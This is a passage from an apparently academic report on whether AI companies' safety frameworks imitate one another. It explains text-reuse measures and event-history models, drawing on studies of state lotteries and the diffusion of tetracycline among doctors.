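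Version numbers are unreliable for dating changes. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed the text of a file but kept the same address or version label. Two of these changes were material. A researcher who relies on the labels could date a change to the wrong month and get the order of two companies' revisions backwards.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, propose looking at what kind of event precedes revisions to AI companies' safety policies to tell whether the companies are learning from experience or normalising deviance. The idea of normalised deviance comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An organisation repeatedly departs from a safety rule, nothing terrible happens, and people gradually come to see the departure as normal. If AI companies are learning, revisions should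 follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen capability thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, make procedures more permissive, and further entrench clauses about adjusting to competitors.

To adapt this to imitation, a researcher would have to divide the competitive events into rivals' policy changes and rivals' model launches. Revisions that follow a policy change would support imitation, while revisions that follow a launch would point to commercial pressure that several companies may feel at once. Leading companies launch models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a launch, so the researcher should fix both lists, and the length of time that counts as "following", before looking at the revisions.

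Nobody has yet reported running the full test. Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun", because the complete evidence of normalised deviance appears only after a disaster. They also accept that the revision histories fit both of their explanations. Zhu has since measured the direction of change, which is part of what the test needs. Across twelve revisions by seven companies, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. But Zhu did not examine what prompted the revisions. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

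Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may weaken a commitment because it has learned that the original was badly designed, and that it can change its public text without changing what it does internally. The 75% figure therefore doesn't necessarily favour normalised deviance. The companies' own explanations are of limited help. By Zhu's stricter measure, a reader could not properly identify 64% of material changes from the company's account of the revision, and companies left weakenings unidentified more often than strengthenings.

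A product launch and a safety finding can also coincide. Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025, the same month it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections. It is impossible to tell from the date whether the launch or the biological safety finding behind those protections prompted the revision. A draft of version 2.2 from before the biological tests would be more useful, because it would show which changes Anthropic was already planning.

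## What similar wording can show

Publication dates show whether one company could have copied another, and comparing the documents can help show whether it did. A company that drafts a policy from someone else's text usually keeps some of the wording, because rewriting every sentence takes effort and lawyers like language that somebody has already checked. Researchers call this text reuse. But two companies working from the same government template will also share wording, even if neither has read the other's policy.

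### Four measures of similarity

Suppose company A writes, "We will pause training if safeguards are not ready." Company B later writes, "We will pause training if the required safeguards are not ready," and company C writes, "Development stops until protections are in place." B's sentence looks like an edited copy of A's, while C's expresses much the same idea in other words.

The simplest measure is the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common. A's sentence contains seven three-word sequences, such as "will pause training", and B's contains nine. They share five of the eleven distinct sequences, an overlap of 45%. A and C share none.

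Cosine similarity compares how often each word appears in two texts and ignores word order. Researchers usually give common words less weight, for example by multiplying each count by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the word. Among twelve frameworks, a word found in all twelve gets a weight of zero, and a word found in only two gets about 1.8. If *a* and *b* are the weighted counts for two documents, their similarity is

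Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²).

The cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, if three words have weighted counts of 2, 1 and 2 in one document and 1, 2 and 2 in the other. A score of 1 means the two documents use the weighted words in the same proportions. But "the board may overrule the safety officer" and "the safety officer may overrule the board" also score 1, although they give final authority to different people. And two companies that write independently about biological weapons will both use words like "pathogen", so a high score may only mean that the documents cover the same subject.

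Local alignment looks for the best-matching stretch of two texts and tolerates small edits. The usual method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA and proteins. Let *H*(*i*, *j*) be the score of the best match that ends at word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other. Then

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − 1},

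where *s* is 2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The last two terms charge one point for skipping a word. Because the score can never fall below zero, the algorithm can start afresh anywhere, and so it can find one copied paragraph in two otherwise unrelated documents. A's and B's sentences have nine words in common, worth 18 points, and lose two for B's insertion of "the required", which leaves 16.

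An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and researchers compare the lists with the same cosine formula.

| Measure | A and B (edited copy) | A and C (paraphrase) | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared three-word sequences | 45% | 0% | Copied words |
| Cosine of weighted word counts | High | Close to zero | Shared vocabulary |
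| Local alignment | 16 points of a possible 18 | 2 points | Copied words, even after small edits |
| Embeddings | High | Fairly high | Shared ideas, copied or not |

Only embeddings are likely to connect A's sentence with C's. But they would also connect two pause clauses written independently, so a match in meaning is much weaker evidence of copying than a long match in wording.

### Removing the template

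Suppose company B's policy is 10,000 words long, and local alignment matches 3,000 of those words to passages in company A's earlier policy. If 2,800 of the 3,000 words also appear in a template that the government sent to both companies, the 30% overlap is much weaker evidence that B copied A, because both companies could have taken those words from the template.

| Passages in B's policy | Words | Share of B's policy |
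|---|---|---|
| Match A's policy | 3,000 | 30% |
| Match A's policy and the template | 2,800 | 28% |
| Match A's policy but not the template | 200 | 2% |

If officials wrote the template before A wrote its policy, both companies probably filled it in, and the text gives little reason to think that B copied A. The remaining 2% (200 words) could be the most important part of the policy if it defines a threshold for biological weapons, but would mean very little if it only covers regular reviews of the document. Some overlap happens by chance, so it would also help to know how much B's policy overlaps with policies it cannot have drawn on, such as those of companies in other industries.

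The conclusion changes if officials wrote the template after A's policy and took the 2,800 words from it. In that case, A influenced B through the government, and the researcher removed the evidence of that influence along with the template's wording. The 2% figure is an estimate of what B copied directly from A. The researcher can't use it to measure A's total effect on B without also knowing where the template came from.

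Small changes to the template can help show whether B copied from A. Suppose the template asks for a review "every year", A changes this to "every twelve months", and B also has "every twelve months". One such match proves little, but if B repeats a dozen of A's changes, it almost certainly worked from A's version.

### Working out who copied whom

All four measures give the same score whichever document came first, so a researcher needs other clues to infer the direction of copying. Successive drafts are among the best. A California State Assembly analysis of an early version of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted law lowers the number of deaths to 50. OpenAI's compliance framework also uses 50, so it draws on the later text. A company document that used 100 would probably derive from the early version.

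Legislators also renamed the documents the bill required, from "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks", according to the California State Assembly. Meta had published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, before that change, so legislators may have taken the term from a company. In December, two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a document whose title begins "Frontier Artificial Intelligence". The law is a more likely reason for that change than Meta's example.

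The earliest versions matter most in tracing shared wording, because later ones can suggest the wrong source. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 and OpenAI's of April 2025 both contain the words "develop a highly dangerous novel threat", as the passages collected by METR show. Microsoft's is the earlier of these two, but OpenAI had published its first version in December 2023. In 2024, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" under that version because the model could help experts plan known biological threats. Microsoft's "medium" level also concerns help for an existing expert with a known threat, so Microsoft more likely borrowed from OpenAI than the reverse, at least for this part of the scale.

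Distinctive choices are another clue, especially numbers that a company could easily have set differently. In its 2024 framework, which Zhu quotes, Naver aimed to evaluate its models every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had said it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and after every three months of further training. Anthropic's first policy had also used three months, but with a fourfold increase. The shared figure of six suggests that Google DeepMind was Naver's source, although an adviser could also have recommended the same schedule to both companies.

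Unusual terms work the same way, provided they really are unusual. OpenAI titled its compliance document *Frontier Governance Framework*, a title Microsoft had already been using for more than a year. The match is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because seven of the twelve companies' main frameworks have "frontier" in the title and nine have "framework". Only "governance" sets the title apart, and that word is common in corporate policies.

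The term "net new", which OpenAI acknowledges taking partly from Meta, is more unusual and could be more informative. Zhu found that by 28 March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework with a slightly different file under the same version number. Meta had changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of "net new", which turned a complete list into a list of examples. If another company reproduced the definition, the abbreviation could show which of the two files its staff had used.

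Repeated mistakes are the most convincing clue, because nobody has a good reason to make the same mistake independently. In its compliance framework, OpenAI describes its incident response as available "27/7/365", evidently meaning 24/7/365. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand companies would make this slip independently, and that half of those copying the passage would fail to correct it. Finding the slip in another company's framework would then multiply the odds of copying by 500, far more than a three-month gap between publication dates could. The researcher would still have to rule out that both companies copied it from an older document.

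The mistake must also be the writer's own. In Zhu's collection, text extracted from an early copy of Microsoft's framework has "lor" where the company wrote "low or", and one passage of OpenAI's framework appears twice. Both faults come from the PDF files, so a researcher should check the original pages before treating an error as evidence.

### What text-reuse studies have found elsewhere

Political scientists have used these methods to follow ideas through legislatures. Few bills in the US Congress become law, but legislators often move language from a failed bill into one that passes, so a legislator whose own bills all fail may still have contributed to a major law. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp used local alignment to find reused passages, and traced parts of the 2010 Affordable Care Act to other bills in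 the same Congress. They also had to separate meaningful matches from the standard phrases that appear throughout legislation.

In *Text as Policy* (2020), Fridolin Linder, Bruce Desmarais and colleagues tested the approach on about 500,000 state bills. They checked their similarity scores against other evidence. Bills shared more text when their sponsors were ideologically similar, and when the National Conference of State Legislatures had classed them as covering the same policy. Pairs of states that shared more text were also more likely to be linked in existing estimates of which states follow which. They also found that bills by Republicans in different states resembled one another more than bills by Democrats in different states did. Republicans may have copied one another more, but they may also have made more use of model bills from the same advocacy groups.

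Company codes of ethics are a closer parallel to safety frameworks. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, federal law and stock exchange rules pushed American companies to adopt such codes. In *Commonality in Codes of Ethics* (2009), Margaret Forster, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald compared the codes of S&P 500 companies and found that many shared whole sentences. The rules explain why so many companies had a code, but not why different companies would choose identical sentences. Those sentences could have come from other companies' codes or from the law firms that drafted the codes.

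Linder and colleagues' checks are worth repeating on AI companies' frameworks before anyone relies on a similarity score. Successive versions of one company's framework should score much higher than frameworks from different companies. The method should also detect the borrowings from Anthropic and Meta that OpenAI has acknowledged. If it misses those, its failure to find copying elsewhere would be weak evidence that none occurred.

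### A collection of 43 framework versions

Zhu's review of the research on AI safety frameworks doesn't mention a study of text reuse between companies, and neither does the review by Stelling and colleagues. There may be no such study yet, but most of the material for one is available. Zhu has released 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and a list of nine related documents. The collection includes the extracted text and publication date of almost all of them.

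Zhu built the collection to measure how much of each revision a company discloses. The comparisons cover 710 commitments, always between two versions of the same company's policy. They show, for example, how Meta's 2026 framework differs from its 2025 framework, but not whether the new material resembles Google DeepMind's framework.

The 173 commitments that Zhu coded as additions are probably the most useful for studying imitation. They had no counterpart in the previous version of the company's framework, so the company cannot have carried them over from it. Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of them and Anthropic's version 3.0 for 26. A researcher could compare each addition with every framework that other companies had already published, using local alignment to find copied wording and embeddings to find copied ideas. Making the same comparison with frameworks published later would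 give a rough idea of how many matches to expect without copying, though some of those later frameworks may have borrowed from the addition.

Zhu collected only company documents, so the researcher would have to add the laws, the drafts of the European code and METR's templates. Methods that match words will miss copying across languages, although some embeddings can detect it. METR offered one of its templates in English, French and Chinese, and Naver's original framework is publicly available in English only as a summary.

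OpenAI published its compliance framework in May 2026, when Anthropic's was at version 1.1. Anthropic has since withdrawn that version, which dates from March, and Zhu could obtain only the July one. If the July text resembles OpenAI's, either company could have copied the other. A saved copy of the March text could rule out one direction of copying.

### Similar headings, different substance

METR's list of nine common elements shows how similar the frameworks are in outline. The passages METR quotes on biological weapons also have much in common. Seven companies describe a dangerous level of help to non-experts or people with limited resources.

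| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
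| Magic | Non-experts | Make a viable pandemic agent |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Carry out the complex laboratory work behind known weapons |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Microsoft | People with medium skills, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known weapon |

An embedding would probably place most of these passages close together, but a search for shared word sequences would find almost nothing because each company has its own wording. OpenAI, for instance, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a baseline "without generative AI". The two comparisons express nearly the same idea, but their phrasing shares only the word "baseline". The companies may have copied the idea and reworded it, or biosecurity specialists may have given them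 all the same advice.

The companies differ more in what they promise to do. METR finds some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. But when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, the median for risk governance was only 20%, even though a company that adopted its peers' best provisions would have reached 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft briefly mentioned a similar role. If the others had copied Anthropic's whole policy, more of them would presumably have such an officer. The evidence better fits companies borrowing an outline and leaving out the provisions that would constrain them most.

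The frameworks also share some weaknesses. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on finding dangers nobody has yet identified. Companies could inherit these gaps from a common outline, but they could also leave something out because nobody knows how to do it well. A shared omission is therefore much weaker evidence of imitation than a shared mistake.

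Frameworks can also become more alike without any new matching text. In 2025 Meta's response to a model in its "high" risk category was "Do not release". In April 2026 Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", which is closer to OpenAI's rule that such a model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A comparison of the two companies' wording might miss this change, but a researcher who coded what each rule requires would see it. Stelling and colleagues' scores could be a starting point for that coding, although they involve judgement and measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

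### A compliance framework beside its statute

OpenAI's compliance framework shows that one document can have many sources. The company wrote it to meet Californian and European requirements, and its definition of severe harm closely follows the one in the Californian law, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Part of the definition | SB 53 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
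| Type of risk | "foreseeable and material risk" | "foreseeable and material risks" |
| Source of the risk | "development, storage, use, or deployment" | The same words |
| Harm to people | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people | More than 50 deaths |
| Harm to property | More than $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Event | "a single incident" | "a single incident" |

OpenAI's definition doesn't mention serious injuries, but it introduces its figures with "including", so it may still cover them. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and lists murder, assault, extortion and theft. California's law lists the same four crimes in the same order. Even if OpenAI had chosen these four independently, a random ordering would match the law's only one time in 24.

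The four kinds of risk in OpenAI's framework come from the European code. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's definition of the cyber risk shares twenty consecutive words with METR's template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), beginning "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". OpenAI probably took this passage from the code rather than from METR, because METR based its template mainly on the code and OpenAI's definition continues with a list of examples, such as automated vulnerability discovery, that METR's lacks. METR probably took the passage from the code too, and shortened it.

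OpenAI also reused its own wording. The compliance framework's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the "High" threshold of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. If OpenAI borrowed part of that threshold from another company when it wrote the earlier policy, the borrowed wording would reappear in the compliance framework, and a researcher who compared only the compliance documents would date the borrowing to the wrong year.

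California's 30-day rule for justifying material changes shows why removing the wording of one template isn't enough. According to Zhu, Anthropic's compliance framework follows the rule "almost verbatim" and adds a changelog. OpenAI likewise promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days. The Californian provision doesn't mention a changelog, but the European code asks for one, which is enough to explain why both companies include it. A researcher who removed only the Californian wording could miss this and conclude that OpenAI took the changelog from Anthropic.

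The code also explains some vocabulary that would otherwise look distinctive. OpenAI promises to keep its framework "state-of-the-art", an unusual phrase for a company to use about its own policy. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". The code also requires "systemic risk tiers". Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance frameworks both sort dangers into "tiers", which neither company's main policy did in 2025.

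Removing the law's wording can also hide company influence. In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislators therefore based the requirement that OpenAI's document addresses partly on what companies were already doing. They did not name a company, and their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't appear to come from one, so this is evidence that the industry's example influenced the law, but not that Anthropic's wording did.

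Wording can also pass from a law to a company and then to another law. In a proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with the one in California's SB 53, which it credits in a footnote. If another legislature adopted the proposal, its law would closely match a document by Anthropic. Without the footnote, a researcher might credit Anthropic with a definition that California's legislators had written.

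### Boilerplate and language models

Standard legal and technical phrases produce matches that have nothing to do with AI policy. OpenAI writes that it protects model weights with encryption "at rest and in transit" and with multi-factor authentication, and many companies write the same about their customers' data. If only two of the twelve frameworks contained such a phrase, the weighting formula would give it a high score for rarity. Researchers can reduce this error by calculating the phrase weights from thousands of ordinary corporate policies instead of the twelve frameworks. They should also read the highest-scoring matches themselves, since a program cannot easily distinguish a legal formality from the substance of a commitment.

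Drafting with language models is a newer source of error. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that by late 2024 up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases was written with the help of language models. They also cite research in which people who wrote with a model produced more similar work. Two policy teams that ask the same model for a first draft could therefore end up with similar sentences without reading each other's policies. The problem is probably worse for the frameworks of 2025 and 2026 than for those of 2023, when fewer people wrote this way.

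The model may itself have learned from the early adopter. Anthropic's policy has been online since September 2023, so later models have very likely trained on it or on discussions of it. If a company asks one of them for a safety framework and gets Anthropic's structure, Anthropic has influenced that company through the model, even if nobody there opened Anthropic's document.

A company can also conceal copying by giving a language model a competitor's policy and asking for the same rules in different words. This takes a few minutes and removes most of the matching sequences. A low word-overlap score is therefore weaker evidence of independent drafting than it was when people had to rewrite by hand.

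Researchers could estimate how much similarity comes from the models by having several of them draft a framework many times from the legal requirements alone. If a phrase recurred in these drafts, its appearance in two companies' policies would be only weak evidence of imitation. Running the same test on a model trained before September 2023 would show which of the phrases models produced without Anthropic's policy in their training data.

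## What event-history models can show

If a company adopts a framework because a competitor has one, but writes it in different words, text comparison can miss the influence. To look for such influence, social scientists use event-history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study patient survival. They follow many potential adopters over time and ask whether those with closer connections to earlier adopters were more likely to adopt next.

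### The hazard model

The analysis divides time into periods, such as quarters, and in each one considers only the companies that could still adopt. These companies are the risk set. Anthropic left it when it published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI left it that December. Let *hᵢₜ* be company *i*'s hazard in period *t*, its chance of adopting while it is still in the risk set. A common model of the hazard is

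logit(*hᵢₜ*) = *aₜ* + *b*·*xᵢ* + *r* Σⱼ *wᵢⱼyⱼ*(*t* − 1).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log[*h*/(1 − *h*)]. It is 0 for a probability of 50% and about −2.9 for 5%. Working with log-odds lets the researcher add the terms on the right without predicting a probability below 0 or above 1.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *aₜ* | Whatever affects every company's chance of adopting in period *t* | A summit deadline |
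| *xᵢ* and *b* | The company's own characteristics, and how much they matter | Its size, or whether it has a safety team |
| *yⱼ*(*t* − 1) | 1 if company *j* had adopted by the end of the previous period, otherwise 0 | 1 for Anthropic from the last quarter of 2023 |
| *wᵢⱼ* | How closely company *i* is connected to company *j* | High for two companies that hire the same researchers |
| *r* | How much exposure to earlier adopters raises the log-odds | Above zero if companies imitate one another |

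The sum at the end of the formula is the company's exposure. Suppose company B gives Anthropic a weight of 0.6 and OpenAI a weight of 0.4. Its exposure is 0.6 once Anthropic has adopted and 1 once both have. If *r* is 1.5, Anthropic's adoption adds 0.9 to B's log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 2.5. If B had a 5% chance of adopting in a quarter, that chance rises to 11%.

The formula assumes that each earlier adopter adds to the log-odds in proportion to its weight. A cautious board might instead wait until two respected competitors had acted. A model with a strict threshold would often be wrong too. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which many people adopted something after only one of their contacts had.

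### When every company has the same exposure

The hardest term to estimate is *r*. Anthropic's policy was public, so every large developer could read it on the same day. If they all gave it equal attention, their exposure would be the same in any given quarter. Both *aₜ* and *r* times exposure would then change over time but not differ between companies, so adding more companies to the data would not help to separate them.

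The adoption record illustrates the problem. The table covers the nineteen companies other than Anthropic that METR lists as having made the Seoul promise. It counts xAI's draft as an adoption and assumes that Magic published in the third quarter of 2024.

| Quarter | Earlier adopters | Companies at risk | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Q1 2024 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
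| Q2 2024 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Q3 2024 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| Q4 2024 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Q1 2025 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Each later quarter of 2025 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the share of companies adopting rose from 5% to 47%, an increase of about 2.8 in the log-odds. Over the same period, the number of earlier adopters rose from one to five. The whole increase could be explained by each new adopter doubling the odds for the rest, but it could also be explained by the Paris deadline alone, and any mixture of the two would fit these two quarters equally well.

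A researcher could try to solve this by assuming that *aₜ* was constant, but the other quarters contradict that. The same fifteen companies faced the same five earlier adopters in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. None adopted in the earlier quarter, and seven did in the later one. If each earlier adopter doubled the odds, each of the eight remaining companies would have had about a 99% chance of adopting in the following quarter, but none did. The deadline explains this pattern better, as the adoption dates also suggest. Some of the seven may still have been responding to a particular competitor, but a model that gives every company the same exposure cannot detect this.

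To estimate *r*, a researcher needs companies whose exposure differs within the same quarter for reasons unrelated to how ready they were to adopt. Suppose companies B and C are equally prepared to write a framework, but B's staff often meet company A's because their offices are close together. If companies like B regularly adopt before companies like C, a common deadline can't explain the difference, because both faced it.

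### The reflection problem

Economists faced a similar difficulty in measuring how groups influence their members. People in a group may behave alike because they influence one another, because of the kind of group it is, or because something outside affects them all. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called this the reflection problem, because it is like watching a person and a mirror image move almost together and asking which one causes the other to move.

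Suppose that a company's safety effort, *y*, depends on its own size, *z*, the average effort in its group, *ȳ*, and the average size of companies in the group, *z̄*:

*y* = *α* + *βȳ* + *γz̄* + *ηz*.

Here *β* measures imitation, and *γ* measures a direct effect of being among large companies, such as more attention from regulators. Averaging the equation over the group shows that *ȳ* depends only on *z̄*. Substituting the result back in gives

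*y* = *α*/(1 − *β*) + [(*γ* + *βη*)/(1 − *β*)]*z̄* + *ηz*.

A researcher can work out *η* and the fraction in square brackets from the data, but not *β* and *γ* separately. If *η* and the fraction both equal 1, for example, the data would be the same whether there is considerable imitation (*β* = 0.5) and no direct effect of the group's size (*γ* = 0), or no imitation (*β* = 0) and a direct effect of 1 (*γ* = 1).

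According to Manski, a researcher can't infer group influence without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. Inference is most promising when the characteristics that define the groups are moderately related to those that directly affect behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who treats "frontier AI companies" as a group, because they belong to it for the same reason they need safety frameworks: they train the most capable models.

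The problem is easier to solve when companies pay attention to several groups, as Cohen-Cole (2004) showed. For instance, Microsoft competes with Amazon in cloud computing and with OpenAI in selling AI models, so its rivals differ from those of either company. Such overlaps can help to separate *β* from *γ*, but they don't remove the effect of an unmeasured pressure that several companies felt.

The hazard model uses adoptions from the previous period, so two companies' decisions don't automatically explain each other. This works only if the model uses the right delay. A company that expects a rival to publish a framework may hurry to publish first, and the model would then treat the reacting company as the leader.

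### Connected companies are often alike

Companies with different levels of exposure usually differ in other ways too. People tend to form connections with others like them, which sociologists call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that if the similarity involves a trait researchers haven't measured, they can't separate homophily from influence in the data without strong assumptions.

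For two AI companies, the trait might be concern about catastrophic risk:

A's adoption ← A's concern → connection between A and B ← B's concern → B's adoption.

Companies that worry about catastrophes hire from one another and send staff to the same workshops. If two companies are connected and one is worried, the other probably is too. One company's adoption of a safety practice therefore predicts the other's, even if neither influences the other.

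A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose no company imitates another. Half the companies are concerned about catastrophic risk and have a 40% chance of adopting in a given quarter, while the others have a 10% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the concerned companies have close ties to the early adopter, compared with 20% of the others. Then 34% of the companies with close ties adopt that quarter, and 16% of the rest do. In a model that left out concern, close ties would appear to multiply the odds of adoption by 2.7.

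The direction of a connection doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. Some researchers had argued that it is a sign of influence if Joey's past behaviour is more strongly linked to Ian's later behaviour than Ian's past behaviour is to Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of a 400-person network in which nobody influenced anybody, and this asymmetry appeared in about 77% of them. Later adopters of safety frameworks probably watch Anthropic more closely than Anthropic watches them, but an asymmetry in the estimates would not by itself show that they copied Anthropic.

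Influence can also make an irrelevant trait look important. In another of their simulations, people copied their neighbours' choices at random, and similar people tended to be neighbours. A trait with no effect on anyone's choices still came to predict them. So if a study found that large American companies were more likely to adopt frameworks, the cause might be their size and nationality, or they might just have copied one another.

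One remedy Shalizi and Thomas discuss is to find a third party who is just as similar but could not have had influence. Among AI companies, this might be a developer that adopted a safety policy and kept it secret. If similar companies also adopted one soon afterwards, the researcher would learn how much of the pattern can come from similarity alone. Any stronger pattern around a published policy would be better evidence of influence.

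Another remedy is to measure as many traits as possible. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied the spread of a mobile service among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network. They compared people whose contacts had adopted the service with people whose contacts had not, matching them on 46 characteristics. They concluded that methods without this matching had overstated influence by 300% to 700%. As Shalizi and Thomas point out, even this method can't remove the effect of a trait that none of the 46 characteristics captures. With only twenty companies, a researcher would have trouble matching on even two or three characteristics.

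Organisations can also learn the same lesson separately. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter compared governments that learn only from their own policies with governments that also learn from one another's. The two versions of their model were similar enough that much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. AI companies that test similar models and discover similar dangers could likewise appear to be imitating one another when they are not.

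### State lotteries and pairs of states

Political scientists have used event-history models mostly to study American states. In *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, Berry and Berry (1990) followed the 48 mainland states from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted a lottery, to 1986, by which time 27 states had one. Each state supplied one observation a year until it adopted a lottery. This gave 857 observations in the main analysis, of which only about 3% were adoptions.

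They found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if more of its neighbours already had one, even after allowing for its finances, elections, income, religion and party politics. The coefficient for neighbours was almost three times its standard error. For an otherwise average state with poor finances in an election year, the predicted chance of adoption was 2% if no neighbour had a lottery and 30% if six did. It makes sense that neighbours matter here, because people can cross the border and spend their money on the other state's tickets.

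However, the model had no separate term for each year. As more states turned to lotteries to raise money, the typical state also had more neighbours with lotteries, so the model's estimate of neighbours' influence may include part of a national trend. Lutter's later study, *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007*, also found that regional competition mattered, alongside finances, politics and how legitimate lotteries seemed.

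Berry and Berry also reported that neighbours had more effect on states that already had strong reasons to adopt a lottery, but their equation has no term for this interaction. The curve they used to turn scores into probabilities gets steeper as the probability approaches 50%, so any positive effect of neighbours looks larger in states that were already likely to adopt. In a state that was unlikely to adopt, with average finances and an election the year before, four neighbouring lotteries raised the predicted chance of adoption only from 0.1% to 2.2%. The same mistake in a study of AI companies could lead researchers to conclude that companies under government pressure were especially prone to imitation.

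Later studies looked at pairs of states to find out whose policies each state copied. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) examined changes to a public health insurance programme for children and found that states were more likely to copy states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. This pattern is more specific than copying neighbours, so it is harder to explain by a general trend.

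In *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009), Frederick Boehmke showed that the method could lead researchers to mistake convergence for copying. If every state moves towards the same policy for its own reasons, many pairs of states become more alike. He corrected for this by counting only pairs in which one state could copy the other, which excludes pairs that already have the same policy.

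Analysing pairs of AI companies would make the data look more plentiful than they are. In the first quarter of 2025, fifteen companies without frameworks could each have copied any of five earlier adopters, which makes 75 pairs. Seven of the fifteen adopted frameworks, so only seven decisions produced 35 apparent cases of copying. Boehmke's correction wouldn't remove any of these cases, even if all seven companies were only meeting the summit deadline. Pairs would be more useful for studying individual provisions, because a company can adopt one rival's threshold without adopting another's.

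### Doctors and a new antibiotic

The best-known warning about these models comes from a 1950s study by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel of how a new antibiotic, tetracycline, spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities. Their book on it, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard example of people adopting something because their colleagues had. Others used the data to work out which colleagues mattered. For instance, Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, compared the influence of doctors who talked to one another with that of doctors in similar network positions, who might have been competing for status.

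Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, noticed that none of this work had accounted for the marketing of tetracycline. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted for an average of two mailings a week to every doctor in the United States in the first year. It also advertised heavily in medical journals and sent representatives to visit doctors. The drug was a modest improvement on familiar ones and cost patients no more, so doctors had little reason to wait for a colleague's opinion.

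They reanalysed the records of 121 doctors over 17 months, during which 105 adopted the drug. They used four measures of exposure to colleagues who had already adopted it. Without marketing in the model, the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with maximum exposure as for one with none, depending on the measure. They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, giving older advertisements less weight. None of the four exposure effects remained statistically significant, while Lederle's advertising predicted adoption whichever exposure measure was used.

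The advertising figures varied from month to month but were the same for every doctor, so they played much the same role as *aₜ* in the hazard model. Exposure to colleagues had risen alongside Lederle's advertising, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, so the data contained little information for separating their effects. This weakens the original evidence for imitation, but it doesn't prove that doctors had no influence on one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that they could have missed subtle influence, for example if advertising told doctors about the drug and colleagues then persuaded them to try it. A later reanalysis, which gave each city its own baseline in each month, found that a doctor's network did contribute to adoption.

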